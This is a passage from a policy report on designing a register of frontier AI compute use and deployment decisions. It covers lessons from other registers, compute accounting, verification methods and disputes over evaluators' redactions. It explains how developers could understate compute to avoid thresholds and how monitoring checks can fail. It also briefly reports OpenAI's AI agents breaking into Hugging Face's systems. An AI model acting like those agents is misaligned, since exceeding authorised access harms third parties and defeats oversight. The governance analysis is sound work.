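The Dutch national register is larger, with roughly a thousand entries by 2025, many of them from municipalities. It is a weaker test of a mandatory register because no general law compels publication. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they used or were trying out. They named 433, about 5% of which were in the register. Some of the 433 were experiments that might not belong there, but the length of the register was still a misleading measure of Dutch openness.

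US law requires federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, with exceptions for defence and intelligence. In 2022, Stanford researchers found that about half or more of the agencies they examined had not published one. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed inventories from 20 agencies, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five agencies had given complete information for every use, and some had listed things that turned out not to be AI. By December 2024 the inventories had grown to more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies, which could reflect more AI use, better reporting or both.

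In the British and Dutch cases, auditors found the missing entries by asking the agencies directly and comparing their answers with the list, which nobody could have done by reading the register alone. This would be easier with frontier AI because an auditor would need to question perhaps a dozen companies, but it would work only if the companies answered.

### Pollution: did emissions fall, or only reports of emissions?

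The US Toxics Release Inventory is the best evidence that a register can change what filers do. Congress created it in 1986, after the gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India. Factories that handle more than a set quantity of a listed chemical must report each year how much they release into the air, water and land. The law makes these figures public but does not limit the releases.

The economist James Hamilton found that listed companies in the US Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of about $4.1 million in market value on the day its first figures came out in 1989. Konar and Cohen later found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen the most went on to cut their reported emissions more than their industry peers. Reported releases of the original set of chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999.

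How much of the reported fall was real is disputed. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so the register can't be credited with all of it. Factories usually estimate their releases, so a new estimating method can lower the reported figures even if actual releases stay the same. In 1990 the National Wildlife Federation examined some of the largest early reductions and attributed most of them to changes in methods, reporting rules and production.

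Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared factories' pollution reports with government air monitor readings and found that the readings did not always show the large drops that factories reported. They also checked the first digits of both sets of numbers. In many natural sets of figures, about 30% start with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, but made-up numbers often don't follow this pattern. For lead and nitric acid, the monitor readings fitted the pattern and the factories' reports did not, which suggests that some factories were reporting inaccurately.

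The reporting threshold also made releases appear to fall more than they did. Suppose a factory processes 26,000 pounds of a chemical and releases 3,000. The next year it processes 24,000 pounds and releases 2,800. The threshold for processing is 25,000 pounds, so the factory no longer has to report, and its releases appear to fall by 3,000 pounds when they really fell by 200. Lori Bennear estimated that this effect could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. A compute register with a cut-off at 10^26 operations would have the same problem, since a developer could train its next model with slightly less compute and not have to report it.

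A regulator can officially reduce the information in a register by changing the reporting rules. In 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency let more factories report to the Toxics Release Inventory on a short form that left out release quantities. Congress reversed the change in 2009. The agency had made the change through public rulemaking, so opponents at least knew what to oppose.

This case resembles an AI register in that companies report their own figures, often estimates, and care how they look to investors and neighbours. But the checks on those figures would work poorly for AI. About 20,000 factories report, which gives statisticians plenty of digits to test, while a dozen developers would supply too few. Nor could anything like an air monitor outside a data centre reveal how many operations went into a particular model.

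### The UK company register before 2023

The register run by Companies House, the British registrar of companies, was heavily used, and a 2019 government study estimated that its data was worth between £1 billion and £3 billion a year to users. But anyone could file false information. Until Parliament reformed the system in 2023, the registrar had to accept almost any filing that was complete and in the right format, and it had no general power to check whether the contents were true.

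From 2016 companies also had to name the people who controlled them, usually anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness analysed the entries for more than four million companies. It found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two, including one not yet born, and five people who supposedly controlled more than 6,000 companies between them. More than 335,000 companies declared that they had no such owner, which can be true if many people hold small stakes but could also be a way to avoid naming one.

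False filing was a crime, but the first prosecution came only in 2018. The defendant was a businessman who had set up a company in the name of Vince Cable, then the minister responsible for business, to show how easy it was to file false information. Heavy penalties did little because no official was looking for false entries.

The 2023 law lets the registrar question, reject and remove suspicious information, and it requires directors and owners to verify their identities. The identity checks became compulsory in November 2025, with a year for existing companies to comply, so it is too early to know how much more accurate the register will become.

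A register of frontier AI developers would avoid many of these problems. Companies House had to process filings from millions of companies, many of them tiny and some of them fake. The leading AI developers are well known, and a registrar could examine each of their filings by hand. But a false compute figure would be harder to spot than a filing that lists a two-year-old as running a company. If a developer reported a training run of 8 × 10^26 operations as 2 × 10^26, the figure would look plausible, so the registrar would need access to information beyond the filing to check it.

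## What should an entry contain, and how could its figures be checked?

A compute total such as "2 × 10^26 operations" is almost impossible to check on its own. If the entry also gives the chips, the dates and the site, the registrar can redo the arithmetic and compare each part with someone else's records, such as a cloud provider's bills. Many of the fields below are useful mainly because they help check the others.

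### The compute entry

The table shows an invented entry for one cluster (a large group of linked chips) over 90 days, next to the information two existing proposals cover. McKernon and colleagues designed a registry that developers would fill in before releasing a model. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what companies could tell the public or governments before a large training run starts.

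| Field | Invented entry | McKernon and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Example Labs Inc. | Yes, with address and registration number | Yes |
| Site or cloud provider | Own data centre, Ohio | Own premises or cloud, and the provider's name | Location, owner and main energy source |
| Period | 1 July to 28 September | No | Expected start and end of training |
| Chips | 100,000 Nvidia H100s | Recommended, but less strongly | Only the cluster's total computing power |
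| Chip-hours | 216 million | No | No |
| Total operations | 2.7 × 10^26 | For training and later fine-tuning, to within 10% | Expected figure for the run |
| Split of chip-hours | Pre-training 55%, reinforcement learning 15%, serving users 15%, internal research 10%, safety work 5% | No | No |

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for good answers.

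Neither proposal covers how a company divides its chips among these uses. Both are about models, and a model's entry has no natural place for chips used all quarter to answer customers' questions. A register that covers allocation therefore needs an entry for each cluster and period as well as one for each model. The figures in the two kinds of entry should agree. If the 70% of the cluster used for training was all used for one model, that model's entry should show about 1.9 × 10^26 operations from this site.

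The split should also be broken down by type of chip. The hardware tables in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) show that an Nvidia GB200 does about seven times as many operations an hour as the older A100. A company could therefore give its newest chips to automated research and its oldest to safety work without changing the percentages.

The proposals differ on how much detail an entry should give about the site. McKernon and colleagues advise against collecting detailed hardware information, partly because it could help saboteurs or hackers choose a target. Belfield takes that risk seriously but thinks the locations of the largest clusters will become obvious anyway, since satellites can often detect their gas turbines and grid connections.

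### The decision entry

A deployment decision needs different fields. This one is also invented:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Example-4.1 |
| Decision | Release to approved business customers only |
| Date | 12 November |
| Decision-maker | Chief executive, after a vote of the safety committee |
| Evidence relied on | Internal cyber-attack tests of 20 October; outside test report of 3 November |
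| Conditions | No download of the model's weights; review after 60 days |
| Dissent | One of five committee members wanted four more weeks of outside testing |
| Replaces | Decision 17 (internal use only), 2 October |

McKernon and colleagues would record a unique name for each version, whether it is on the market, when it was deployed and the results of any tests the developer ran. They do not ask who made the decision or whether anyone objected.

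Belfield adds an entry before training, in which a company would name the internal teams and outside bodies due to test the model and say how many weeks they would have. If the company promises outside testers six weeks, but the release entry cites a report dated two weeks after training ended, anyone who reads both entries can see the four-week shortfall and ask about it.

The same fields work for government decisions. The nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's models would have produced two linked entries, one for the order and one for lifting it. The evidence field would have been hard to fill in, because the government had no published criteria to cite.

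Neither proposal has a field for dissent, so a decision that split a committee three to two would look the same as a unanimous one. Companies would probably resist this field more than any other. It might also lead committee members to raise their objections off the record. Publishing a vote count and a sentence of reasons, without names, would reduce that risk.

### From chips to operations

The standard way to work out compute from hardware is:

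total operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful work. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so for the invented cluster at 35% utilisation:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 operations

Chip-hours are simpler because they leave out speed and utilisation. Over the quarter, 100,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 216 million chip-hours. Moving 5% of them to another purpose means moving 10.8 million chip-hours, the same as reassigning 5,000 chips for the whole quarter. At 35% utilisation, those chips could do about 1.4 × 10^25 operations in that time, enough to train a model past the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The entire share for safety work in the invented entry is also 5%.

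Allocation figures therefore need a tighter tolerance than training totals. McKernon and colleagues would accept a training figure within 10% of an independent assessment, which seems fair for a number that depends on estimates. But 10% of 216 million chip-hours is 21.6 million, so an error within that tolerance could be twice the size of the shift readers most want to see. A company should be able to report chip-hours more accurately, because it can count them from job logs and bills.

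There is a second way to estimate training compute, and it starts from the model. The European Commission accepts either method, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. For most language models the usual formula is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

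A registrar can use the two methods to check each other and ask about any discrepancy. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on roughly 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, which gives 3.9 × 10^25 operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25. Rahman also cites a Meta report of hardware failures during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would do about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 54 days, so either utilisation was nearer 50% or the run lasted longer than the period in the failure report.

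Belfield extends this idea to the whole entry. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between compute, data, model size and performance. The dates, compute, amount of data and expected capability in an honest filing should therefore roughly agree. A developer that wants to understate its compute would have to falsify several fields consistently, which is harder than changing one number but still possible. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the formula needs the number of active parameters. McKernon and colleagues ask for both the total and the active number.

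### How a run can end up below a threshold

The cluster above is well past 10^26 operations at any reasonable utilisation, but for a smaller run the utilisation figure can decide whether it crosses the American threshold. Over 90 days, 40,000 of the same chips would do 1.09 × 10^26 operations at 35% utilisation, which is above the threshold, and 9.3 × 10^25 at 30%, which is below it. A developer that rounds its utilisation down, or uses the average from a bad week, can therefore avoid being covered by the law without changing anything about the model.

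The peak speed is just as ambiguous, because it depends on the number format. The figure of 10^15 operations a second for an H100 assumes 16-bit numbers, and the chip is about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit ones. If a developer trains in 8-bit but multiplies its measured utilisation by the 16-bit peak, it will report about half the compute it used. An entry should therefore state the number format and how the developer measured utilisation.

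A compute figure also depends on which operations are counted. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Repeating every prediction step adds two operations to the six in the formula, so a run of 9 × 10^25 operations by the formula would take 1.2 × 10^26 on the actual chips. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting the operations the hardware performed, and criticise earlier guidance that left out recomputation and abandoned branches of a project.

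What counts as "training" matters even more. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. A developer that generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. If it merges the weights of existing models, it must also count the compute used to train them.

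Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10^25 for generating data, a total of 1.05 × 10^26. If the developer kept a tenth of the generated data and counted only the operations used to produce that tenth, the total would fall to about 9.2 × 10^25.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, creates the largest gap. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. Its developer made it partly by distilling a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, but the $6 million leaves out the compute for training R1. Casper and colleagues say that guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would allow this omission. The Commission's rules would count R1's training compute.

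Casper and colleagues sensibly suggest leaving out the compute behind free, openly available models and data, since anyone can use them and their records are patchy. But they would still count the compute behind anything the developer itself released in the previous six months or so. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-finished model, carry on training it and count only the later training.

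They would also exempt work done purely to reduce risks to society, so that a company doesn't avoid safety tests to stay under a threshold. But a lot of safety work also makes a model more useful, and companies have a reason to apply the label too broadly. They would require a developer to justify each exemption in a report that an auditor can check. The same rule would suit the "safety work" line of an allocation entry, and anything that also improves capabilities would go under research.

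The European Commission excludes evaluations from a model's training compute, along with exploratory experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them. That is defensible if the aim is to measure one model. But a company could use half its chips for such experiments, and that use would appear only in an allocation entry, not in any model's training compute.

An itemised entry is better than a total, because readers who disagree with the counting rule can add the lines up differently. Casper and colleagues want a line for each activity, giving its purpose, the calculation, and the reasons for any estimate or exemption. They also want a separate threshold for cost, because a developer that buys a service from another company may not know how much compute the service used but will have the invoice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) put the computing cost of a final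 training run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million. Prices fall over time, so a cost threshold would need regular updates as well.

### When to file, and what should trigger an update

McKernon and colleagues would require developers to register a model before its public release, but not during development, because a developer can't give the final compute or test results halfway through training and many models never leave the lab. They accept that a model could do harm before release, and that governments should eventually have visibility into development too. The delay matters for a public register, as the weeks of internal use of Mythos Preview showed.

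Belfield prefers an early warning. If testers know when a run will end, they can have staff ready. The company knows the planned dates and compute anyway, so the paperwork should take little extra work. The main drawback is that competitors could work out a release date. The EU's confidential notification is already an early warning of this kind, and it must include the provider's compute estimate and method, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

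The quarterly reports in the abandoned US rule of 2024 would also have covered plans for the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly filing would put constant pressure on developers and add little, so they chose twice a year. Filing twice a year is reasonable for facts about a model, which mostly stay the same, but it works less well for compute allocation.

Whole training runs can fit between half-yearly filings. Rahman applies a formula from the research group Epoch AI which suggests that, at current rates of progress, a run longer than about four and a half months makes little sense, because the company would do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. Long reporting periods also make short changes harder to see. If a company moves 30% of its chips to automated research for one month, the half-yearly average changes by only five percentage points, while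 the quarterly average changes by ten.

Under a workable schedule, the developer would file expected dates and compute before training, replace them with actual figures soon after the run ends, and file a decision entry whenever it releases, restricts or withdraws the model. It would also file allocation figures every quarter. Once the expected end date passes, anyone reading the register could see that a run still marked "in progress" is overdue.

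Further training, a new site, a change in the conditions of release or the discovery of an error should also trigger an update between the regular dates. Size thresholds are harder to set. McKernon and colleagues would require a full new submission when a version exceeds the most capable earlier one in its family by 20%, for example in training compute. If each version is compared only with the one before it, four increases of 19% would double the compute without a full submission. Their twice-yearly updates should reveal some of this growth, but it would be simpler to measure the 20% from the last full submission.

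### Checking the numbers

Every compute rule in force relies on figures that companies report about themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the EU, US and British approaches and found that none had an independent technical way to confirm those figures. The paper rates twenty possible mechanisms by readiness. The ratings come from one author's reading of the literature, but they are a decent guide to what a registrar could use now.

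Cloud providers' records are the easiest place to start checking an entry's figures. Providers already log how many chips each customer uses, of what type and for how long, so that they can bill customers and catch fraud. Ansari rates this check as deployable today. It fails when a company owns its chips, because the company filing the entry then also keeps the records. It is also limited when a run uses several providers, because none of them can see the whole run.

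These records are also much better at confirming total compute use than at showing how it was split. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that the same chips could spend a month on one large training run, on several small ones or on serving users, and the chip-hours would be identical. To tell these uses apart, a provider has to look at patterns in power, network traffic and chip activity. In cooperative settings, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but Ansari found no systematic test against customers who were deliberately disguising their work. An allocation register also needs to distinguish safety research from other research, which is harder than recognising training because both may run nearly the same code.

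Chip sales give an upper limit on the computing power a company owns. If sales records show that a company owns 130,000 chips and its entries cover 100,000, 30,000 chips are unaccounted for, or about 65 million chip-hours a quarter. Some may be broken or still in boxes, but the company would have to say so. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, so tracking them from the start would be easier. Ansari thinks that a full chip registry needs engineering work but no new science, and that customs data can already be analysed.

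Electricity use is a cruder check. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of cooling and networking, 100,000 chips draw around 140 megawatts. A site that never draws more than 60 megawatts can't be running them all at full load. But a meter reading can't show whether utilisation was 30% or 35%, or whether the chips were training AI or running, say, climate simulations. Power monitoring would be a poor basis for a fine, because Ansari found no published estimate of how often it would raise a false alarm.

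On-site audits can go further, since an auditor can count chips, read job logs and compare them with invoices. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, though too labour-intensive to be continuous. The main limit may be what the company allows. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the only outside investigation at OpenAI afterwards. Three researchers spent six days at its offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

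A compute auditor would need logs and accounts more than access to the model, so some of those limits would matter less, though the power to redact would matter just as much. Goyal and colleagues also ran experiments on how much access auditors need, but these tested for unfairness, manipulated answers and lies, so they don't show how many logs an auditor would need to confirm a compute figure.

Measuring compute inside the chip seems like the best way to check the figures, but it is also the furthest from being ready. H100s already have counters that track operations, but these were designed for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's firmware can tamper with them. They might be good enough for companies that want to cooperate. Nobody has a working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one and another four years for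 it to spread widely, so if a project began now, the meters would be in wide use by the early to mid-2030s.

Developers could also save copies of the model at intervals during training and record the data used in between. A checker would then repeat a few of those stretches and see whether the results match. This could confirm that a declared run happened roughly as described, but Ansari judges that this method, too, still needs basic development. It would not detect a run that the developer never declared.

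That gap is harder to close if developers don't need one huge site. Rahman modelled training spread over many small sites and concluded that it could cross existing compute thresholds without any single site being large enough to attract attention. The estimates extrapolate from much smaller real runs and are very uncertain above 10^26 operations. Rahman suggests a chip registry, rewards and protection for whistleblowers, and inspections. Spreading training across sites is less efficient, so a company with customers and investors has little reason to do it just to avoid a disclosure rule.

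### Is training compute still worth recording?

Many researchers now doubt that training compute is a good indicator of risk. Even the European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes. Part of the problem is that reaching a given level of performance takes less and less compute. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the amount needed halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years.

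The newer objection is about inference, the computation a model does when someone uses it. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustrative example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one go, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can use more computation for each answer. The compute thresholds the paper reviews do not count any inference compute, so a developer could gain a lot of capability while staying well below them. Software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks has a similar effect.

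Ansari concludes that training compute is useful for picking out models that need a closer look, but can't be the whole system. That seems right, but it is a much weaker objection to a register that records allocation than to one that contains only a training total. If a company moves a fifth of its chips from pre-training to running automated researchers, its next model's training compute may go down while the compute recorded for internal research jumps. The chips that serve users matter as well. Rahman cites an estimate that the compute spent on using a model over its lifetime is generally within a factor of ten of the compute spent on training it.

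An allocation entry would still leave out a lot about inference. Fifty million chip-hours of inference could mean billions of short chats or a few customers running thousands of agents around the clock, and those carry very different risks. The register could include the share used by long-running agents, if regulators could agree on what "long-running" means. Recording individual queries would be a mistake because it would expose what users do. Once a developer lets people download a model, most of the computing happens on machines the developer doesn't own and can't report on.

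## What may be kept from the public?

A company that filled in every field honestly would reveal a lot about its plans to rivals. Suppose Example Labs, the invented company from the sample entries, uses 55% of its chip-hours for pre-training and 15% for reinforcement learning in one quarter, then 25% and 45% in the next. Competitors would learn where its researchers expect the next gains to come from, months before they could tell from its products. Most current proposals address this by having companies report such figures to a government in confidence, but that also hides them from outsiders who might catch a mistake or a lie.

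### The case for telling only the regulator

Companies mostly object that compute figures are business secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company can't share publicly.

A safety case for secrecy can also be made, since disclosure could feed a race between AI developers. When Anthropic cut material from an outside report on its research in November, it said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. McKernon and colleagues also worried about feeding a race. The argument may be right, even though it suits the company.

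Publishing site details could help attackers or foreign spies, but this risk is fairly easy to avoid. The public entry can name the state, and the registrar can keep the address confidential.

Companies may also tell a regulator more if nobody else will read it, and ARI seems to rely on this in its blueprint. Besides the quarterly filings, developers would have four business days to report any material change in how far they had automated their research. The blueprint would keep all of this confidential, protect trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests, and never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone.

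Some evidence suggests that companies are franker in private. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

The main proposals differ on what should be public. ARI limits its public summaries to safety matters because it considers them less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, calls for more disclosure about deployment decisions. Developers would publish how they make these decisions, "with appropriate redactions", as well as what government testers found and how the developers responded. But measurements of how far AI is speeding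 up its own development would go to CAISI. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would give outside evaluators 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent risks.

### The case for publishing

A confidential filing is useful only while the regulator is willing and able to act on it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology critique of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) warns that an agency which keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. Political superiors can also silence an agency, as reportedly happened to CAISI this year. If companies had been sending CAISI confidential compute figures, the public would not have known whether anyone was still reading them.

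Outsiders also can't contest information that is withheld from them. DeVito and colleagues found thousands of late clinical trials because they could download the whole register. By contrast, only an evaluator with access to private information could properly test Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

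ARI's annual aggregate report would not fill this gap. Suppose five companies of equal size file, and four use 10% of their compute for autonomous research while the fifth uses 50%. Readers would see an average of 18%, the same as if all five used 18%.

The commercial objection may be weaker than companies suggest. In September, Anthropic published a snapshot of its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This doesn't contradict what it wrote in October, since a company can choose which figures to release and when, but it suggests that some allocation figures can be public without ruining the company. The case for secrecy is strong for future plans and exact sites, but much weaker for how a company used its chips last year.

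### Who edits the evaluators' reports?

As a compromise, Anthropic and OpenAI both offer to let outside evaluators see confidential information and publish their conclusions. In autumn 2026 the companies and the evaluators argued over who would control the published text.

OpenAI used to control most of what the public learned about testing of its models. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company said that evaluators needed its approval to publish results from testing before a model's release, and that it had the final say over what went into system cards.

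In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters then reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies worried that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Reuters also saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

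Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve whole reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

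NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and six people working inside the company, but even they can't see customer data or the models' architecture.

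In its reports of 5 November, for example, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, although METR published its conclusion that it had observed none that would stop further acceleration. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

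On 16 November, OpenAI announced its terms for METR and three other research groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's account of its agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public knows least about.

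Critics replied that this was far from the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI could often choose which staff the evaluators spoke to. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

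The bigger problem for a register is that all this access depends on developers' invitations. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, stood by their August report on the Hugging Face attack. But Reuters notes that they acknowledged the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had affected how they drafted and redacted it. An auditor with a legal right to see the records would have less reason to let that risk affect its reports.

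### Publishing part of an entry

Commercial secrets about compute lose their value over time, so a register could publish figures after a delay instead of withholding them permanently. If the registrar published each quarter's allocation six months after the quarter ended, the figures for July to September would appear at the end of March. By Rahman's estimate of how long a training run can usefully last, any run under way in September would normally be over by then. The drawback is that a sudden shift towards automated research would stay hidden from the public for between six and nine months, so the regulator would still need the figures immediately. The company should also have to commit to its figure when it files, for instance by publishing a hash of it, so that it can't substitute a better one later.

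Ranges can be published immediately, but they can hide large changes. With one range from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 operations and another from there to 10^27, readers could tell a run of 2 × 10^26 from one of 8 × 10^26. But a company could triple the size of its runs, from 3.2 × 10^26 to 9.6 × 10^26, without leaving its range. Ranges for compute allocation need to be much narrower. If Example Labs raised the share of its compute used for internal research from 11% to 19%, a range of 10% to 20% would hide a change of about 17 million chip-hours a quarter.

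A range can also mislead when the actual figure is just below its upper limit. Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" gave only such a limit. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The registrar can keep the exact figures in a sealed annex that auditors can open. Khan wants a similar arrangement for OpenAI's transparency reports, with an unredacted copy filed with a regulator so that someone can check whether the public version is complete. The public would see the auditor's verdict without the evidence behind it, so the auditor must at least be free to announce that the annex doesn't support the public entry. The annexes would also be a very attractive target for hackers, since together they would hold every leading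 developer's secrets.

Whichever method a register uses, it should mark every place where something is missing, or readers will mistake a shortened entry for a complete one. Adding a marker takes almost no effort, though the marker can't always be informative. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

### New York's redaction clause

Section 1421(5) of New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers' safety frameworks and transparency reports, is an example of a marker rule. Under the New York State Legislature's text, a developer may redact what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted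 information for five years.

Suppose Example Labs releases a model and removes from its report a paragraph describing a way around the model's safeguards. A helpful marker would read, "One paragraph withheld for cybersecurity. It describes a method of bypassing our safeguards that we have not yet fixed." A vague one would read, "Withheld: trade secrets and security." The law doesn't specify how much detail is enough, so a company could argue that the vague version complies.

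The clause also doesn't assign anyone to check the redactions. The company keeps the original and doesn't have to file a copy with the state, and the text doesn't specify when the five years start. If a large developer fails to publish a compliant document, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. That probably covers improper redactions, but the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect one. Smaller frontier developers have the same redaction duties but don't face this penalty, and the Act gives members of the public no right to sue.

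The state could fix some of this without a new law. The Act lets the state office consider additional reporting requirements and mentions having developers send it their frameworks, so the office could perhaps ask for unredacted copies.

The clause would do little if copied unchanged into a compute register, because a company could call nearly every line of its allocation entry a trade secret and leave it blank with a proper justification. The register would need to list the fields that a filer can never withhold.

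### The closed part of the EU database

The EU's database of high-risk AI systems has a closed section for policing and migration systems, which withholds whole entries from the public without a case-by-case decision about what is sensitive. Article 49(4) of the AI Act lets providers omit some information even from this section, including the description of what data a system uses and how it works.

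The national authorities that can read these entries are data protection authorities or bodies with similar independence, so the police don't supervise themselves. A closed section is simple to run and leaves companies and police forces little room to argue about individual fields. But it hides harmless entries along with sensitive ones, and the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish even a count. The public page looks the same whether a country's police forces use two registered systems or forty. Publishing the number of closed entries by country and purpose would reveal very little sensitive information.

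### Promises of secrecy in US law

In the United States, a government that publishes a company's trade secrets may have to pay for them. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto, then a pesticide maker, had given research data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that disclosing them can amount to "taking" property, for which the Constitution requires compensation.

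The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto filed. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so publishing data from those years could be a taking. After that, companies had notice that the agency could disclose certain data, so a company that still filed in return for permission to sell a pesticide had no reasonable expectation of secrecy. Even for data from the protected years, Monsanto could only seek compensation, not stop the disclosure.

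A legislature should decide what will be public before the first company files. If Congress promised confidentiality in 2027 and opened the files in 2031, companies could claim compensation for the disclosure of four years of filings. A promise of secrecy also makes it harder to obtain filings through freedom-of-information requests. In 2019 the Supreme Court held, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, that an agency can withhold commercial information without showing that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, if the company keeps the information private and supplied it under an assurance of privacy.

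Warning companies in advance may not be enough. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though the companies knew about the rule. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court described Monsanto's bargain as a licence to sell dangerous chemicals, and refused to treat the ordinary sale of food as a similar government benefit. New York's rule that a large developer can't operate a frontier model without a current filing looks a bit like a licence, but it is unclear whether a court would treat operating a model more like selling dangerous chemicals or selling food.

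A company would also have to show that the figure is a trade secret, which is hard if the company has already published it. Free-speech objections to compulsory disclosure are separate from trade-secret claims.

### Names and privacy in Europe

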